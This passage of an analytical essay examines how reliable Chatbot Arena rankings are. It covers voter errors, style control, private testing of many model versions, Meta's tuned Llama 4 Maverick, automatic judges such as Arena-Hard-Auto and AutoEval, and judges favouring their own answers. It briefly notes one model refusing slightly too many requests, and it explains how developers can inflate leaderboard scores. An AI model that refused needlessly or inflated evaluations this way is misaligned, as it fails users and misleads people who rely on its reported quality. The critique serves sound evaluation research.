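It gives two examples of voters choosing an answer with a factual error that was quick to find. In one, a visitor preferred an answer that invented when Dorothy speaks a certain line in *The Wizard of Oz* to one that placed the line correctly. In the other, the winning answer equated the size of a round 9-inch cake pan with that of a 9-by-13-inch rectangular pan. The rectangular pan has an area of 117 square inches and the round one about 64, so a baker who trusted that answer would have had nearly twice as much batter as the round pan should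 hold.

The 52% figure is much harder to use. The post does not explain how Surge chose the votes, who judged them, how long they took or how they counted ties. The heading above the figure calls the votes wrong, but people can disagree about a poem or a travel plan without either side making an error. If every comparison had a winner, judges who tossed a coin would have disagreed with about 50% of the votes. It is hard to believe that votes are no better than chance when students who spent several minutes on each battle agreed with 73% to 83% of them. Ties may explain part of the difference. With ties included, Chou and colleagues' experts disagreed with voters on 44% of image battles and with each other on 41%. Newer models with more similar answers, or a sample picked for its doubtful votes, could explain some of the rest.

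Two of the post's other claims are also too strong. It offers no measurements to support the figure of two seconds. Its claim that the platform had no quality control is wrong, because Chiang and colleagues had already described a statistical test for unusual voters in 2024. The test compares a person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. On a trial set, its stricter version flagged 13 of 25 users who had typed repetitive or meaningless prompts, and 1 of 25 ordinary users. It therefore missed almost half of the first group, and it cannot detect someone who reads carelessly but votes as most people do. The test also does not address Surge's underlying complaint that no one checks whether the voter noticed a false statement.

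Surge and Arena both have money at stake. According to Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*, public benchmarks help firms like Surge sell data, research and evaluations, while Arena depends more heavily on trust in its public leaderboard. The people behind the 2024 studies also had an interest in the results, because they ran the platform whose votes they were checking. But they published their samples and methods in enough detail for readers to find the weaknesses. Paying judges doesn't guarantee that they will be careful, either. In *LMArena is a cancer on AI*, a forum thread started by jumploops and named after Surge's post, one commenter objected that paid judges will aim for the highest payout rather than the quality of the result.

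### Voters who became harder to please

Agreement between voters and experts may also change over time, since voters may judge the same answers by a different standard a year later. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) looked for a change in voters' standards in 1,260,967 Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only battles between models that did not change, because the developer had published a dated, fixed version or the model's files were public, and tracked the verdicts on each of 2,231 pairs of models over time.

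For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. The share rose in all 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes both in mid-2023 and in 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The share of ordinary ties did not change, so the extra "both are bad" votes came from people who would otherwise have picked a winner.

Harder prompts could produce the same pattern, so the team looked at easy English prompts separately and still found a rise of 1.30 points a month. The rise also persisted between changes to the website and in each of the seven most common languages. The same voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month, so a change in who was voting does not fully explain the rise. Newcomers in 2024 were also harsher on their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023. Having just seen a strong model made no difference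 to how harshly people voted. Chen and colleagues conclude that people adjust slowly to the general level of AI, so a model that hasn't changed seems to get worse. Their evidence is limited because they recognised voters by network address, which several people can share, and because the published log labels the prompts but omits their text.

Voters' choices between two answers were much steadier. From January to August 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes had a trend of 0.00 points a month. A total change of more than about 2 points in either direction over that period is unlikely. The share was less steady in 2023. It fell by up to 9.4 points in the first months, when there were few votes on a small set of early models, and by 2024 it had recovered only part of that loss.

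In the expert studies, an agreement rate that includes ties is likely to become outdated quickly, because a growing share of voters reject both answers. A rate based only on decisive votes should stay current for longer. Steady results don't prove that the votes are accurate, though. Chen and colleagues defined the stronger model by the votes themselves, so voters who always overrated long answers would have produced the same flat line.

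The drift can also change the scores without changing the order. Suppose 64 of every 100 votes are decisive, the stronger model wins two thirds of those, and the rest count as half a win for each model. The stronger model then scores 60.7%, a lead of about 75 points. If only 50 of every 100 votes are decisive, it scores 58.3% and its lead falls to about 58 points, even though it still wins two thirds of the decisive votes.

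### The dispute over expert authority

Arena's founders object to using expert judgement as the standard for assessing votes, as the comparisons above do. According to an AI-assisted ZDNet Korea summary of *Gaming the Arena*, Hind's (2025) study of the platform's rise, co-founder Ion Stoica said that the team had asked experts to evaluate models, but nearly all declined for lack of time. In the same summary, Angelopoulos argues that the world is moving away from treating experts as the final judges of everything, and that people can have a valuable opinion without a doctorate. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Midha, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025), the founders' interview with the investment firm a16z, presents fresh, subjective judgements from millions of users as essential to making AI reliable.

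Critics reply that the problem is relying on preference at all. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues that votes reward answers that seem helpful and do little to enforce factual correctness, honesty or safety. On this view, better statistics cannot fix the ranking, because the votes lack the necessary information. The paper proposes giving users separate, transparent results instead of one combined ranking, which would limit the authority of any single group of judges, including experts.

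Stoica's point about time is a good reason to let the public vote. At four minutes per battle, experts would need about 616,000 hours to judge the 9.2 million votes behind the current text leaderboard. *LitReview Arena* (2026), which compares systems that write reviews of scientific literature, also names the cost of experts as an obstacle to live voting sites, so it collects expert preferences once and stores them in a fixed dataset. But the shortage of experts is a poor reason to leave the public's votes unchecked, because experts could judge a random sample of 1,000 battles in about 67 hours, for some $2,300 at the rate that Zheng and colleagues paid.

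Angelopoulos argues from principle, and the strength of the argument depends on why a voter and an expert disagree. The expert has no special claim to be right if the voter likes a warmer tone than the expert does, but a voter who missed a false statement may not have chosen the answer they wanted. One way to tell these cases apart is to show voters the expert's objection and let them reconsider.

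Zheng and colleagues did something similar with their 58 labellers. Whenever a labeller's choice differed from GPT-4's, they showed the labeller GPT-4's reasoning and asked whether it was reasonable. Labellers said it was in 75% of these cases. They were willing to change their choice in 34%, and in about 41% they called the reasoning reasonable but kept their choice. The labellers were paid students, not Arena visitors, and a fluent explanation can persuade people of something false. A stronger test would show Arena's own voters a verified correction, such as the missing ibuprofen warning, and count how many would still vote for the same answer.

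## How answer style, prompts and private testing move the ranking

Some factors that consistently favour one model have little to do with the quality that experts or tests measure. A model can gain from how it lays out its answers or from the kind of prompts visitors send. Its developer can also test many versions privately on the site and release the one that scored best.

### Length and formatting

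In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* remarks that nobody would have expected it near the top three in a test of peak ability. The article examines the model's battles, particularly those against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reports that GPT-4o-mini wrote in lists with many line breaks, while Claude refused slightly too many requests. Only the needless refusals are a real fault rather than a difference in style.

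That August, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

Here β is a model's strength, each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, and each γ is a weight for how strongly that feature sways voters. The features are length in tokens and the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. LMSYS divides each difference by the sum of the two values, so 520 tokens against 500 counts as a small difference (0.02) and 40 against 20 as a large one (0.33). It then rescales the differences to make the weights comparable, and fits the strengths and weights to the votes together. The resulting scores estimate how the models would do against each other if their answers had the same length and formatting.

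The last two columns of the table show how much an answer gains from being one unit ahead on a feature when the two models are equally strong. They assume that the rescaled unit is one standard deviation, which is the usual choice.

| Feature | Weight | Chance of winning | Equivalent in Arena points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 56.2% | 43 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 50.8% | 5 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 50.6% | 4 |
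| Bold passages | 0.019 | 50.5% | 3 |

Length has about eight times the weight of lists. When LMSYS left length out of the model, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, probably because longer answers contain more lists, so the formatting weights included part of length's effect.

The correction changed the ranking considerably. Models could still share a rank at the time.

| Model | All prompts, before and after | Hard prompts, before and after |
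|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The two small models fell furthest. In its summary, LMSYS counts Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but its own table shows the model staying sixth overall. LMSYS had begun by asking why Claude ranked lower than people's everyday experience suggested it should, and the corrected ranking fits that experience better. This only weakly supports the correction, because the comparison is with a few anecdotes rather than an independent ranking.

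The main difficulty in adjusting for length is that a longer answer can be better because of what it adds. The weight for length comes from comparing battles between the same two models. If A beats B more often when A's answer is unusually long, the program attributes the extra wins to length. But A's answer may be long because it works through the whole problem, and voters may have preferred it for that reason. LMSYS acknowledges this, noting that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. It planned randomised trials to measure the effect of length directly.

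Suppose a model leads a rival by 30 points before style control, and its answers are on average half a standard deviation longer. At the 2024 weight, style control subtracts about 22 points, leaving a lead of 8. If half of the effect of length came from useful content, it should subtract only about 11 points, leaving a lead of 19. The votes and answer lengths are not enough to determine which lead is right.

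Style control also corrects only for the features it has terms for. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) added terms for emoji count and five levels of tone, from very negative to very positive, and warned that positive answers might also tend to be better. None of these terms measures how confident an answer sounds. If the false ibuprofen answer had been as short and plain as the correct one, but more confident, style control would have made no adjustment. In July 2026, Arena launched a separate leaderboard that also accounts for the answers' accuracy.

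A changelog entry from August 2025 suggests that style control was the default by then. In the entry, Arena announced an exception for the search leaderboard, which went back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model because style affected votes differently there. Style weights fitted to one kind of conversation may therefore be wrong for another, and a single average weight for all text prompts may hide similar differences, for example between poems and programs.

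### Expert-level prompts

Arena's visitors don't send a representative sample of the world's questions. They lean towards software developers, and the site limited prompts to 12,000 characters when Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited it. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, their paper, cites a count of 33,000 published conversations in which dozens of questions concerned Star Trek and none mentioned Chaucer. A model gains in the ranking if it is strong on the topics that are popular with these visitors.

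On 5 November 2025 the platform introduced two ways of dividing the prompts more finely. Arena Expert keeps only the most demanding 5.5%, while the older category of hard prompts includes about a third. According to Arena, reasoning depth and specificity decide which prompts qualify. The occupational categories sort prompts into eight fields:

- software and IT services;
- writing, literature and language;
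- life, physical and social science;
- entertainment, sports and media;
- business, management and financial operations;
- mathematics;
- law and government;
- medicine and healthcare.

The names of these categories can be misleading. A help page by Arena (2026) describes the expert prompts as the work of "expert contributors", but a prompt's reasoning depth and specificity don't establish that its writer is an expert. The public casts the votes, so the medicine ranking records which answers to medical questions visitors preferred, whether or not any doctors took part.

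Model rankings change a good deal between general and expert prompts, even with the same public voting. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* (December 2025) compared the general and expert scores of 139 models, all with style control, and called the difference a model's expert advantage. The zero point of each list is arbitrary, so the gaps between models' advantages are the useful figures. The median advantage was +15 among the 42 "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and −9 among the 97 others. If a thinking model and an ordinary one had equal general scores, the thinking model would typically score 24 points higher on expert prompts and win about 53% of decisive votes there.

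Individual models moved much further. Claude Opus 4.5 without thinking scored 1,460 on the general list and 1,545 on expert prompts, while Grok 4.1 scored 1,465 and 1,440. By Arena's formula, Opus would win 49.3% of decisive votes against Grok on the general list and 64.7% on expert prompts. The thinking version of Opus 4.5 gained about 52 points on expert prompts, compared with 85 for the version without thinking, and the early thinking model o1-preview lost 11.

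These exceptions make it hard to attribute the 24-point gap to thinking itself. Thinking models are generally newer, and age alone could explain part of the gap, since GPT-4o and other older models did badly on expert prompts. The largest gap within one company was at Google, where thinking models averaged +16 and the others −29, but the others included the small, open Gemma models, with advantages between −33 and −70. A fairer test would compare the same model with thinking switched on and off, and for Opus 4.5, the version without thinking had the larger advantage.

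Expert rankings also call for caution because they rest on fewer votes. If expert prompts supply 5.5% of a model's votes, its margin of error is roughly four times as wide as on the full list, so a margin of 5 points becomes 21. An advantage of +9, such as Gemini 3 Pro's, could then be due to chance. The 105-point gap between Opus and Grok is too large to be chance alone, although the highest of 139 uncertain figures is likely to be somewhat inflated. LMArena attributes the wider gaps on the expert list to experts' higher standards. But harder questions might produce wider gaps with any voters, because weak and strong answers to them differ more, and some of the extra spread is noise.

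### A changing mix of prompts

The overall ranking effectively averages over whatever people ask, so it can change when the prompts do, even if the models stay the same. Opus 4.5 was 5 points behind Grok 4.1 overall when expert prompts made up 5.5% of the total. If the win rates above hold, Opus won 48.4% of decisive votes on the other prompts. The two models would tie if expert prompts made up about 10% of battles, and Opus would lead if the share were higher.

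The mix of prompts has shifted. In Singh and colleagues' data, the share of prompts in languages other than English grew from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian alone went from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. In May 2026, Arena began to count battles that interrupt an ordinary chat with one model. It noted that these contain longer and harder prompts, with more coding and more detailed instructions. A model that rose in the following weeks may have done so only because the prompts changed.

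At the same time, many prompts are repeated. Singh and colleagues, some of whom work at Cohere, examined 197,217 prompts that the platform had sent to that developer's models in battles. On average, about a fifth of a month's prompts repeated others, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. A developer that sees many of this month's prompts can therefore anticipate some of next month's. Arena gives the most frequent prompts less weight in the scores, but developers still see them.

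### The best of ten

Before releasing a model, a developer may submit several versions to Arena under code names. The votes on each version yield a score that only the developer sees. If the developer releases the highest-scoring version, part of its lead over the others is likely to be luck.

Suppose a company submits ten versions that are all equally good, with a true score of 1,400. After about 1,900 decisive votes each, the standard error of a score is 8 points, so the measured scores will scatter around 1,400, mostly between 1,384 and 1,416. For N equal versions with normally distributed errors, the expected highest score is

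true score + c_N × standard error

where c_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten draws it is 1.54, and 1.54 × 8 is 12.3. The best of the ten will on average seem about 12 points better than it is.

| Versions tested | c_N | Average gain from luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 12 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 16 points |
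| 50 | 2.25 | 18 points |

A 12-point advantage from selection is larger than the 7-point gap between the first two models on the text leaderboard of November 2026. The advantage shrinks if the released version keeps collecting votes, because the new votes played no part in choosing that version. With as many new votes as old ones, the average across all votes is 6 points above the true score, and with nine times as many, it is about 1 point above.

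Versions of a model usually also differ in their true appeal to voters. Suppose that appeal has a standard deviation of 8 points and the measurement error is still 8. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of 11.3, and the best of ten versions scores about 17 points above the average. Half of that lead is luck and disappears with fresh votes. The other 9 points or so remain because voters do prefer this version. If it won votes by being better at mathematics, a mathematics test should show the gain too, but if it won them with friendlier phrasing, the gain may appear only on Arena.

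### The Leaderboard Illusion

Singh and colleagues brought this practice to wide attention in April 2025. They combined records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. To find the private versions, they collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025. They found 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google, seven from Amazon, four from Cohere, two from OpenAI, one from xAI and none from academic laboratories. The team had submitted the four Cohere models for its own experiments. They disclose that the study grew out of Cohere's experience of submitting models, and Cohere competes with the companies that come off badly in it.

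The paper gives inconsistent estimates of the gain from private testing. In one place it reports that testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points in a simulation, and in another that testing twenty raised it by about 50. By the formula above, the versions' scores would need a standard deviation of 65 points to produce the first figure, but only 27 to produce the second. The estimate depends almost entirely on the spread the researchers assume, and LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that they had chosen it arbitrarily. LMArena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is close to the 14 points that the simple calculation gives for equally good versions, where any gain comes from luck.

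Singh and colleagues also tested this by entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model that reads images, without telling the platform that they were the same. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was statistical noise. That is correct, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from this noise.

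### Training on Arena's prompts

Singh and colleagues also object to unequal access to data. A developer that serves its own model receives every prompt that Arena sends to it, so it collects more data when it has more battles and more private versions. When Cohere went from one version on the site to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. The paper estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%. LMArena called a nearly identical figure wrong and gave 40.9% for open models. The two sides defined open models differently. The lower figure leaves out models such as Llama, whose files are public although other parts of their development are not. Adding the paper's 29.7% for those models brings the total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's number.

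To see how much Arena data might help a model, Singh and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model three times, for 1,300 steps each. The runs differed only in the share of training examples that came from Arena battles, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and other material. The researchers then tested the three models on the multiple-choice exam MMLU and on Arena-Hard, where an automatic judge compared each model's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

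| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's headline gain of 112% is a relative increase, from 23.5% to 49.9%, or 26.4 percentage points. Even the best of the three models only matched Llama 3.1 8B. LMArena objected that Arena-Hard has 500 fixed prompts and no human votes, so the result doesn't directly measure scores on the live site. The objection is fair, and a gain measured by one automatic judge might well shrink with real voters. Still, the prompts came from Arena, and the experiment makes it plausible that a developer with more of them could train a model to do better on Arena.

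It is less clear whether such a gain would reflect a real improvement in the model. Singh and colleagues read the flat or slightly lower MMLU results as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model had adapted to one kind of test without improving in general. But practice in answering chat prompts would probably not teach a model new facts about law or chemistry. The model could have become much better at explaining or writing without raising its MMLU score. The small losses could have occurred because the added Arena data reduced the share of other training data. A stronger experiment would have asked experts to judge the answers or checked them for errors.

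### What Arena changed

LMArena denied that it had favoured any developer. It pointed out that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. It had helped Cohere test nine models since the start of 2025, including those that read images. It also argued that a benchmark should help developers find their best model.

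In its first reply, the platform stressed that it published only the score of the model a company released. The programmer Simon Willison thought this avoided the central point, because a company could still test dozens of versions and pick the winner (Willison, 2025, *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*). He asked for a note beside each leading model giving the number of versions tested and all their scores. With that number, a reader could use the table above to estimate how much of a lead might be luck.

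LMArena (2025) changed some of its rules in a policy published in September 2025. The policy states that every developer may test several versions. LMArena now marks the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until enough fresh votes have come in, and it promised a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had complained that 205 of the 243 models had dropped out of battles, although the official list named only 47. LMArena did not adopt their two main proposals, which were to publish the scores of all private versions and to set a fixed limit on their number (they suggested three). Developers could still withdraw a version and receive the conversations from its battles.

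Labeling a score preliminary warns readers that luck may have affected it, and fresh votes reduce that error. Neither helps if the developer has picked or trained a version whose style appeals to Arena's voters more than its other abilities would justify, because the same style will keep the score high in the fresh votes.

### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known example is Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025. One of its models, Maverick, went straight to second place on Chatbot Arena. The press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* says users were puzzled because they did not find it better than models ranked below it. The leaderboard had ranked an experimental version that Meta had "optimized for conversationality", but users had the downloadable version, which had not been optimized in that way.

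In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the platform said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The platform published more than 2,000 of the battles, added the downloadable version to the site and announced new rules. At the start of May, Mark Zuckerberg said in a podcast quoted by Willison that it had been "relatively easy" for Meta's team to tune a version of Maverick that could rank near the top. He said that the released model was "further down" because it had no such tuning.

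Luck in choosing among 27 private versions may have helped a little, but according to Zuckerberg the difference came from deliberate tuning. More votes would not have removed the difference, because visitors preferred the experimental version's answers. The users' disappointment doesn't prove those visitors wrong, since the two groups judged different models. Finding out whether the tuning had made Maverick better or only more likeable would have required giving both versions the same exams and coding tasks.

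## Automatic judges that imitate the crowd

A new model needs days of voting before Arena can rank it, but a developer may want to compare a dozen versions in an afternoon. Researchers have built automatic substitutes for the voters. Some researchers prompt an existing language model to compare answers, and others train a model on past votes to predict new ones. They usually judge both kinds of substitute by how well they reproduce Arena's ranking.

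### How Arena-Hard-Auto works

Li and colleagues built a test called Arena-Hard-Auto from Chatbot Arena's prompts. They started with 200,000 prompts and removed duplicates, prompts in languages other than English and conversations with more than one turn. A program sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then checked each prompt for seven qualities: specificity, knowledge of a field, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world use. Li and colleagues discarded prompts with fewer than six of these qualities and topics that averaged fewer than five. They picked 250 of the roughly 500 remaining topics at random and took two prompts from each.

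Li and colleagues applied the same filtering to WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The filtered prompts produced a ranking with a Spearman correlation of 91.5% with voters' preferences, compared with 45.5% for 250 WildChat prompts drawn at random. Strong models have little chance to stand out on easy prompts, so luck decides more of the order. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the seven qualities used for filtering may favour technical subjects. If they do, the resulting test is a poor guide to how well models handle personal writing, such as letters of condolence.

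The judge scores a model by comparing its 500 answers with those of a fixed baseline, a March 2023 version of GPT-4. The default judge, GPT-4 Turbo, first writes its own solution and then rates the pair on a five-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. It judges every pair twice, swapping the order of the answers, because some judges favour an answer for its position. The resulting 1,000 verdicts per model cost about $20. A program fits the Bradley-Terry model to the verdicts, giving clear losses more weight than narrow ones, and ranks the models by their win rates against the baseline.

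With a fixed baseline, 20 models need only 20 sets of comparisons instead of 190. But the test never compares the models with each other, and it loses precision when they are all far better than the baseline. Suppose one model beats the baseline on 98% of prompts and another on 99%. By Arena's formula, these win rates correspond to leads of 676 and 798 points over the baseline, so the two models would appear to be 122 points apart because of five prompts out of 500. A baseline from 2023 would therefore be nearly useless for ranking the leading models of 2026.

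### One test, several agreement figures

In their abstract, Li and colleagues report a correlation of 98.6% with human preference rankings, the highest of four figures in the paper. All four are for Chatbot Arena's April 2024 ranking, but they differ in which votes the researchers used and where they applied style control, the correction for length and formatting.

| Votes used for comparison | Style control | Spearman correlation |
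|---|---|---|
| All English prompts | None | 93.2% |
| Hard English prompts | None | 96.7% |
| Hard English prompts | On the votes only | 94.9% |
| Hard English prompts | On the votes and the judge's verdicts | 98.6% |

The difference between the first and last rows is larger than it looks. The Kendall correlations in the paper imply that Arena-Hard-Auto ordered 19 of the 190 pairs of models differently from the voters in the first row, but only 6 in the last. The last row is a fair measure of how well the judge and the voters agree once style no longer counts, but the first is more useful for predicting a model's place on the ordinary leaderboard.

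Even the highest figure is weak evidence about closely matched models, because the 20 models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo down to Llama 2 70B. The figure could easily be much lower for a handful of leading models from 2026.

The choice of votes can also change which test seems to match voters best. AlpacaEval, from 2023, is another test with an automatic judge. Its length-corrected version agreed with voters slightly more than MT-bench did on votes from all English prompts (91.9% to 89.9%), but slightly less on style-controlled votes from hard prompts (88.1% to 90.7%).

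Changing the judge made a bigger difference than any of this. The prompts and the models were the same in every row of this table:

| Judge | Spearman correlation | Confidence agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.2% | 90.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 95.2% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 77.0% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro together | 96.5% | 91.5% |

Li and colleagues recommend combining judges, and the last row seems to support this. However, they combined the two judges that already matched Chatbot Arena best, so part of the high figure may come from that choice. It would have been fairer to pick the pair using one set of models and measure its agreement with Chatbot Arena on another.

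A judge's instructions also affect how closely its ranking matches the crowd's. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had several judges assess 16,038 Chatbot Arena battles between 20 models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ranking had a Spearman correlation with the voters' ranking of 96.7% when it used Arena-Hard's instructions and 85.3% when it used AlpacaEval's. Yet it agreed with individual voters almost equally often, on 67.3% and 65.3% of the battles that had a winner. That 2-point difference seems too small to explain the much worse ranking, so the judge's disagreements with voters probably favoured particular models more under AlpacaEval's instructions.

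In the same comparison, the better version disagreed with about one voter in three but still ranked the 20 models almost as the voters did, so a high correlation between rankings is weak evidence of agreement on single verdicts. Automatic verdicts also do not make first place more secure. The Decoder reports that in the study by Huang and colleagues, deleting nine of 49,938 automatic verdicts changed the leader.

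The platform has taken different positions on Arena-Hard. Co-founder Ion Stoica co-wrote the paper that promotes the test as a reliable substitute for human votes, but the platform called it "not representative of Chatbot Arena" in its reply to Singh and colleagues. The two positions are partly compatible, because training can teach a model habits that the automatic judge rates more highly than people do.

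Li and colleagues found one such habit when they varied the instructions given to Llama 3.1 70B. The ordinary model scored 44.5. It scored 53.5 when told to answer in more detail and 37.5 when told to avoid markdown, the markup for headings, lists and bold text. Style control removed the benefit of extra detail, and the researchers concluded that developers could no longer raise a score through length or formatting. But the correction may go too far. After it was applied, the model scored 34.9 when told to use more markdown, compared with 41.7 for the ordinary model. If the instruction changed only the layout, a perfect correction would have given both about the same score.

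### AutoEval

On 30 July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which gives a new model a provisional score before enough people have voted on it. A reward model takes the place of the voters. Arena trained it on millions of votes to give every answer a number, such that answers people prefer get higher numbers. It scores each answer separately and never has to compare two directly. A standard formula then turns the two numbers into a vote:

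A's share of the vote = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B))

Here s_A and s_B are the reward model's scores for the two answers. If A's score is 0.5 higher than B's, A receives 62% of the vote and B 38%. Splitting the vote lets the reward model record a slight preference, whereas a visitor has to choose a winner or declare a tie.

Arena describes four steps for scoring a new model:

1. A program samples prompts from real battles, together with an answer that one of the models gave.
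2. The new model answers the same prompts, and its answer replaces that of the other model in the battle.
3. The reward model scores both answers and casts a fractional vote.
4. The program combines these votes with people's votes on the other models and calculates an Arena score in the usual way.

The process takes less than an hour. Arena labels the result as an AutoEval score and updates it once enough human votes are in.

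To test the method, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and applied it to models released after that date. This is a good design because the reward model could not have seen votes on those models. The rank correlation between the AutoEval scores and the later scores from live votes was above 0.98. AutoEval picked the stronger model over 90% of the time in pairs more than 10 points apart, and every time in pairs more than 15 points apart. However, all these figures come from Arena, which sells evaluations, so an independent test would be valuable.

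AutoEval can place a new model near the top or in the middle of the list, but it isn't precise enough to name the leader. Arena tested it on more than 40 models. If the correlation of 0.98 is Spearman's and covers 40 of them, a typical model could be about two places away from its position in the human ranking. The gap at the top of the November 2026 text leaderboard is 7 points, which is below the 10-point threshold. Live votes are not much better at identifying the leader, since Arena treats models within 5 points of each other as indistinguishable.

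Arena also reports that its reward model predicts individual votes 8 to 10% more accurately than general-purpose judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It attributes the gap to hard prompts with two strong answers, where those judges struggle to choose but the reward model still captures what people prefer. Another possible explanation is that a general-purpose judge might catch a mistake the voter overlooked and choose the other answer, which this comparison would count as an error. Deciding between these explanations requires evidence other than the votes about which answer was better.

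AutoEval could help developers tune models to voters' taste. Arena suggests using it to shortlist models from a large pool before a live evaluation. A company could then screen 50 versions as easily as 10, and if the reward model predicted their appeal correctly, the version it ranked first would also lead in new votes.

### Judges that favour their own answers

A judge that also writes answers may favour its own. On 30 September 2026, Arena published a study which found that AI judges choose their own responses 70% more often than people choose those responses. The increase is relative, so if people chose a model's answers in 40% of battles, a judge with this bias would choose its own in 68%. A high win rate under a model's own judgement does not by itself show bias, because a strong model should win most of its battles whoever judges them. Comparing the judge with people helps to account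 for this difference in quality.

The comparison assumes that people choose the model's answers as often as those answers deserve. For example, a model that has learned that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure will include the warning in its own answer and, as a judge, will probably choose the answer with the warning. If visitors tend to overlook the warning, the model will appear biased towards its own answers even though it has chosen correctly.

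Several researchers have tried to separate deserved self-preference from bias, in one case by testing whether judges recognise their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own texts from those of other models and people with some success. Training models to do this better also increased their self-preference. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng disguised the author by replacing a few words with synonyms. This reduced the bias, which is hard to explain if the judges were responding only to quality. But paraphrasing whole answers could reverse the preference, so hiding the author completely is not a simple fix.

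Other studies use an independent measure of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a judge's verdicts with reference judgements, so that a judge is not called biased for preferring its own answers when they are better. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) uses experts' ratings for the same purpose and examines nine judges. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still gave their own answers higher scores than the experts' ratings justified. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that the question is difficult to settle with subjective tasks, and uses tasks with a correct answer instead.

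Correct answers help, but a model that fails a hard question may also fail to recognise the right answer. If it then picks its own wrong answer, the choice looks like favouritism, although it might have picked another model's wrong answer just as readily. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a baseline for such errors and applied it to 37,448 queries. Only 51% of the apparent findings of self-preference remained statistically significant. So the bias seems real for some judges, but studies without such a baseline have probably found it too often.

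The effect on Arena-Hard-Auto was modest. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo, as the judge, ranked GPT models slightly higher on average than voters did, and Claude models lower. Adding Gemini 1.5 Pro as a second judge reduced the difference. A second judge helps less if it is related to the first or to the models under test. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports that Google's guidance warns of judges giving higher scores to answers from related models. A judge might also give higher scores to a model trained on the judge's own text, because the model may have picked up the judge's style.

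### When judge and voter make the same mistake

AutoEval closely matches the votes, which makes it useful for predicting them, but the match is not additional evidence that the highest-ranked models give the best answers. A reward model trained on many votes like the one in the ibuprofen example would learn to give long, friendly answers high scores, and would probably choose the same wrong answer as the visitor.

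The problem is less direct for a judge not trained on Arena's votes. But if researchers try several judges and keep the one that best reproduces the Arena ranking, they may be selecting for the voters' mistakes as well as their good sense. As a judge, Claude 3 Opus had a correlation of only 77.0% with the voters, but that figure alone doesn't show whether it judged poorly or objected to errors that the voters missed.

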